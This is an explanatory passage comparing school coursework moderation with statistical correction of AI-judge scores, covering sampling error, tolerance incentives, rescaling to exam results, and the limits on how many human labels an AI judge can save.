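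A larger sample doesn't correct for a moderator's harshness. Suppose moderators' severity has a standard deviation of 2 marks, and the gap between a school's mark and a moderator's varies from piece to piece with a standard deviation of 3. With one moderator and *n* pieces, the adjustment has an error of √(4 + 9/*n*) marks.

| Arrangement | Error in the adjustment (marks) |
|---|---|
| One moderator, 15 pieces | 2.1 |
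| One moderator, 100 pieces | 2.0 |
| Two moderators sharing 15 pieces | 1.6 |

On these figures, splitting the same sample between two moderators helps much more than having one moderator read 85 more pieces. Any error in the adjustment affects every student in the school, so it doesn't cancel out between students.

Vidal Rodeiro and Chambers tried a method that spreads each school's work across moderators. Six moderators were shown pairs of portfolios and chose the better one in each pair without seeing the teachers' marks or comments. After 180 comparisons of 30 sports leadership portfolios, the resulting ranking had a reliability of 0.76 and correlated at 0.85 with the final marks. The comparisons took about 12 hours in total, or 25 minutes per portfolio, though one moderator finished all 30 of their comparisons in eight minutes.

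### The incentive to mark generously

Tolerance gives schools a reason to be slightly generous. Tisi and colleagues report a tolerance of 6 percent of the maximum mark for coursework, the same as for samples of exam scripts, and found no research on whether that was reasonable. On a 50-mark piece, if a school gives every student 3 marks too many, the students can keep all 3, but if it gives 4 too many, they can expect to lose all 4. A school that wanted the highest marks would therefore aim just inside the limit. If it went over, its students would lose only marks they shouldn't have had.

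It is unclear how many schools do this. Gill thinks teachers are generous because they want their students to do well, and Tisi and colleagues cite an Ofqual report on GCSE English in 2012 that describes pressure on teachers to get good results. The large share of downward adjustments shows that generosity is common, but the schools that were adjusted down had gone past the limit. An unusually large number of schools just inside the limit would be evidence of deliberate marking to it, but Gill doesn't report how far the accepted marks were from the moderators'.

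Abolishing the tolerance would remove the incentive, but boards would make many adjustments based on noise. In the example above, a single moderator's estimate was typically off by about 2 marks, so a measured gap of 1 or 2 marks is weak evidence about the school's marking.

### Rescaling coursework to exam results

A board can avoid re-marking by using the same students' exam results to set the level of their coursework marks. The Australian state of New South Wales uses this kind of purely statistical moderation for its Higher School Certificate, though Cuff notes that the UK doesn't. In each course, the state rescales a school's assessment marks so that their average equals the average of the students' exam marks. The top assessment mark becomes the group's highest exam mark and, where possible, the bottom assessment mark becomes its lowest exam mark.

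Schools then gain nothing by marking generously, because the exam sets the overall level of the marks. But they still decide the order of their students, and a wrong order can do more damage than in England. Suppose a school gives three students 90, 80 and 70, and they get 75, 90 and 60 in the exam. The rescaled school marks are 90, 75 and 60, so the first student receives the second student's exam mark and the second receives the first's.

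The method also fails when coursework and exams test different abilities. If a school's students are excellent at practical work but ordinary in exams, rescaling lowers their practical marks even if the teachers marked accurately. When a group has only one student, the rescaled mark is that student's exam mark, so the coursework adds no information.

### Correcting an average AI score

Calibrating an AI judge on anchor essays adjusts the score of each essay. Developers often need only an average, such as the share of questions a new model answers correctly. They can have an AI judge score a large number of answers, have people score a small random sample that the judge also scores, and calculate:

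corrected average = average AI score + average of (trusted score − AI score) on the sample

Suppose an AI judge gives 10,000 essays an average of 14.2 marks. On a separate random sample of 200 essays, the judge averages 14.4 and people average 12.9. The judge's average on the sample is 1.5 marks higher, so the corrected average for the 10,000 essays is 14.2 − 1.5 = 12.7.

The corrected average is more precise than the human average of 12.9, which the developer could have used on its own. If the human marks have a standard deviation of 4, the average of 200 of them has a standard error of 4/√200, or 0.28. If the gaps between human and judge marks have a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's 10,000 marks have a standard deviation of 4, the corrected average has a standard error of √(4/200 + 16/10,000), or 0.15. Without the judge, the developer would need about 740 human marks to get the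 same precision.

A correct average doesn't require correct scores. In this example, people gave the judge's four essays 1 mark less than the judge did on average, so the correction subtracts 1 from each score:

| Essay | Trusted mark | AI mark | Corrected AI mark | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 13 | +3 |
| B | 14 | 12 | 11 | −3 |
| C | 12 | 16 | 15 | +3 |
| D | 16 | 14 | 13 | −3 |

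The corrected average of 13 is right, although every score is wrong by 3 marks. These errors are harmless if the developer wants to know how good a model is overall, but not if the essays belong to four students. School moderation is harder than estimating an average because each student receives an adjusted mark.

### Why the gap has to be measured for each model

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an uncorrected judge can rank models backwards. For example, a judge might mark 100 two-choice questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. When a model misses one of the other 20 questions, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge and is marked correct. The judge therefore scores A at 95 and B at 90, although their true scores are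 85 and 90.

The judge marks an answer right if it matches the judge's own answer. A scores 95 points because its answers match the judge's on the 80 questions they both get right and on 15 that they both get wrong. B scores 90. B is the better model but scores lower because its answer differs from the judge's on each additional question it gets right.

Model A needs a correction of −10 points and model B needs none, so a correction measured on one model can make another's score less accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes correcting scores using how often the judge approves right answers and how often it approves wrong ones. These rates can also differ between models, since this judge approves 94 percent of A's right answers and 89 percent of B's.

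### At most half of the trusted labels

Dorner and colleagues also asked how many trusted human labels an AI judge can save when verdicts are simply right or wrong. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, an unbiased correction can save at most a fraction ρ² of those labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted ones. For example, a correlation of 0.6 saves at most 36 percent.

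They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case, a developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 500, however many AI verdicts are available.

The limit exists because a good model makes few mistakes, and the judge's own errors can easily outnumber them. These examples follow from the formula:

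| Model's right answers per 100 | Right answers the judge rejects | Wrong answers the judge approves | Judge's accuracy | Labels saved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 96% | 84% |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 20% |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 44% |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0% |

The last judge approves everything. It is right 90 percent of the time, but its verdicts give the developer no information, so a high agreement rate does not guarantee any saving.

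To get even the 20 percent in the second row, a developer has to give the AI scores less weight than the simple formula does. With full weight, the gaps vary slightly more than the trusted verdicts, so the developer would need 11 percent more labels than without the judge. Dorner and colleagues use a version that chooses the best weight.

In their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the saving was usually below one half and often well below it. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the exception was when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof also applies to newer ones because it depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

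The proof assumes that people correctly label a random sample. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, and that the correction treats the judge as a black box, without modeling which questions are hard for it. Sampling separately from different types of question can help a little, but in the tests it rarely got past the limit.

The main way around the limit is to use a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes half as many, the best possible saving rises from one half to three-quarters. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, anyone who can multiply can check a proposed factorization of a large number, but judging a history essay may take about as much knowledge as writing one.

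### When the trusted marks also come from an AI

In some AI stacks, a stronger model supplies the "trusted" marks. The correction then moves the cheap judge's average to the stronger model's average, whether or not the stronger model is right. If it is wrong, more labels from the same model will only make the wrong figure look more precise.

Shared errors, like those of the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, don't appear in the gap. They also raise the correlation between the two models, so the correction will seem to save more labels than it does.

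A stack can still use a strong model as a middle layer if people mark some of the same work. Suppose a cheap judge scores 100,000 essays, a strong judge also scores a random sample of 2,000, and people mark another random sample of 100 that the strong judge has scored too. The estimate is:

average cheap score + average gap (strong − cheap) + average gap (human − strong)

If the standard deviations are 4 marks for the cheap scores, 3 for the first gap and 2 for the second, the three parts have standard errors of about 0.01, 0.07 and 0.20. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human marks. Doubling the human sample would reduce the total standard error from 0.21 to 0.16, while doubling the strong judge's sample would reduce it only to about 0.206.
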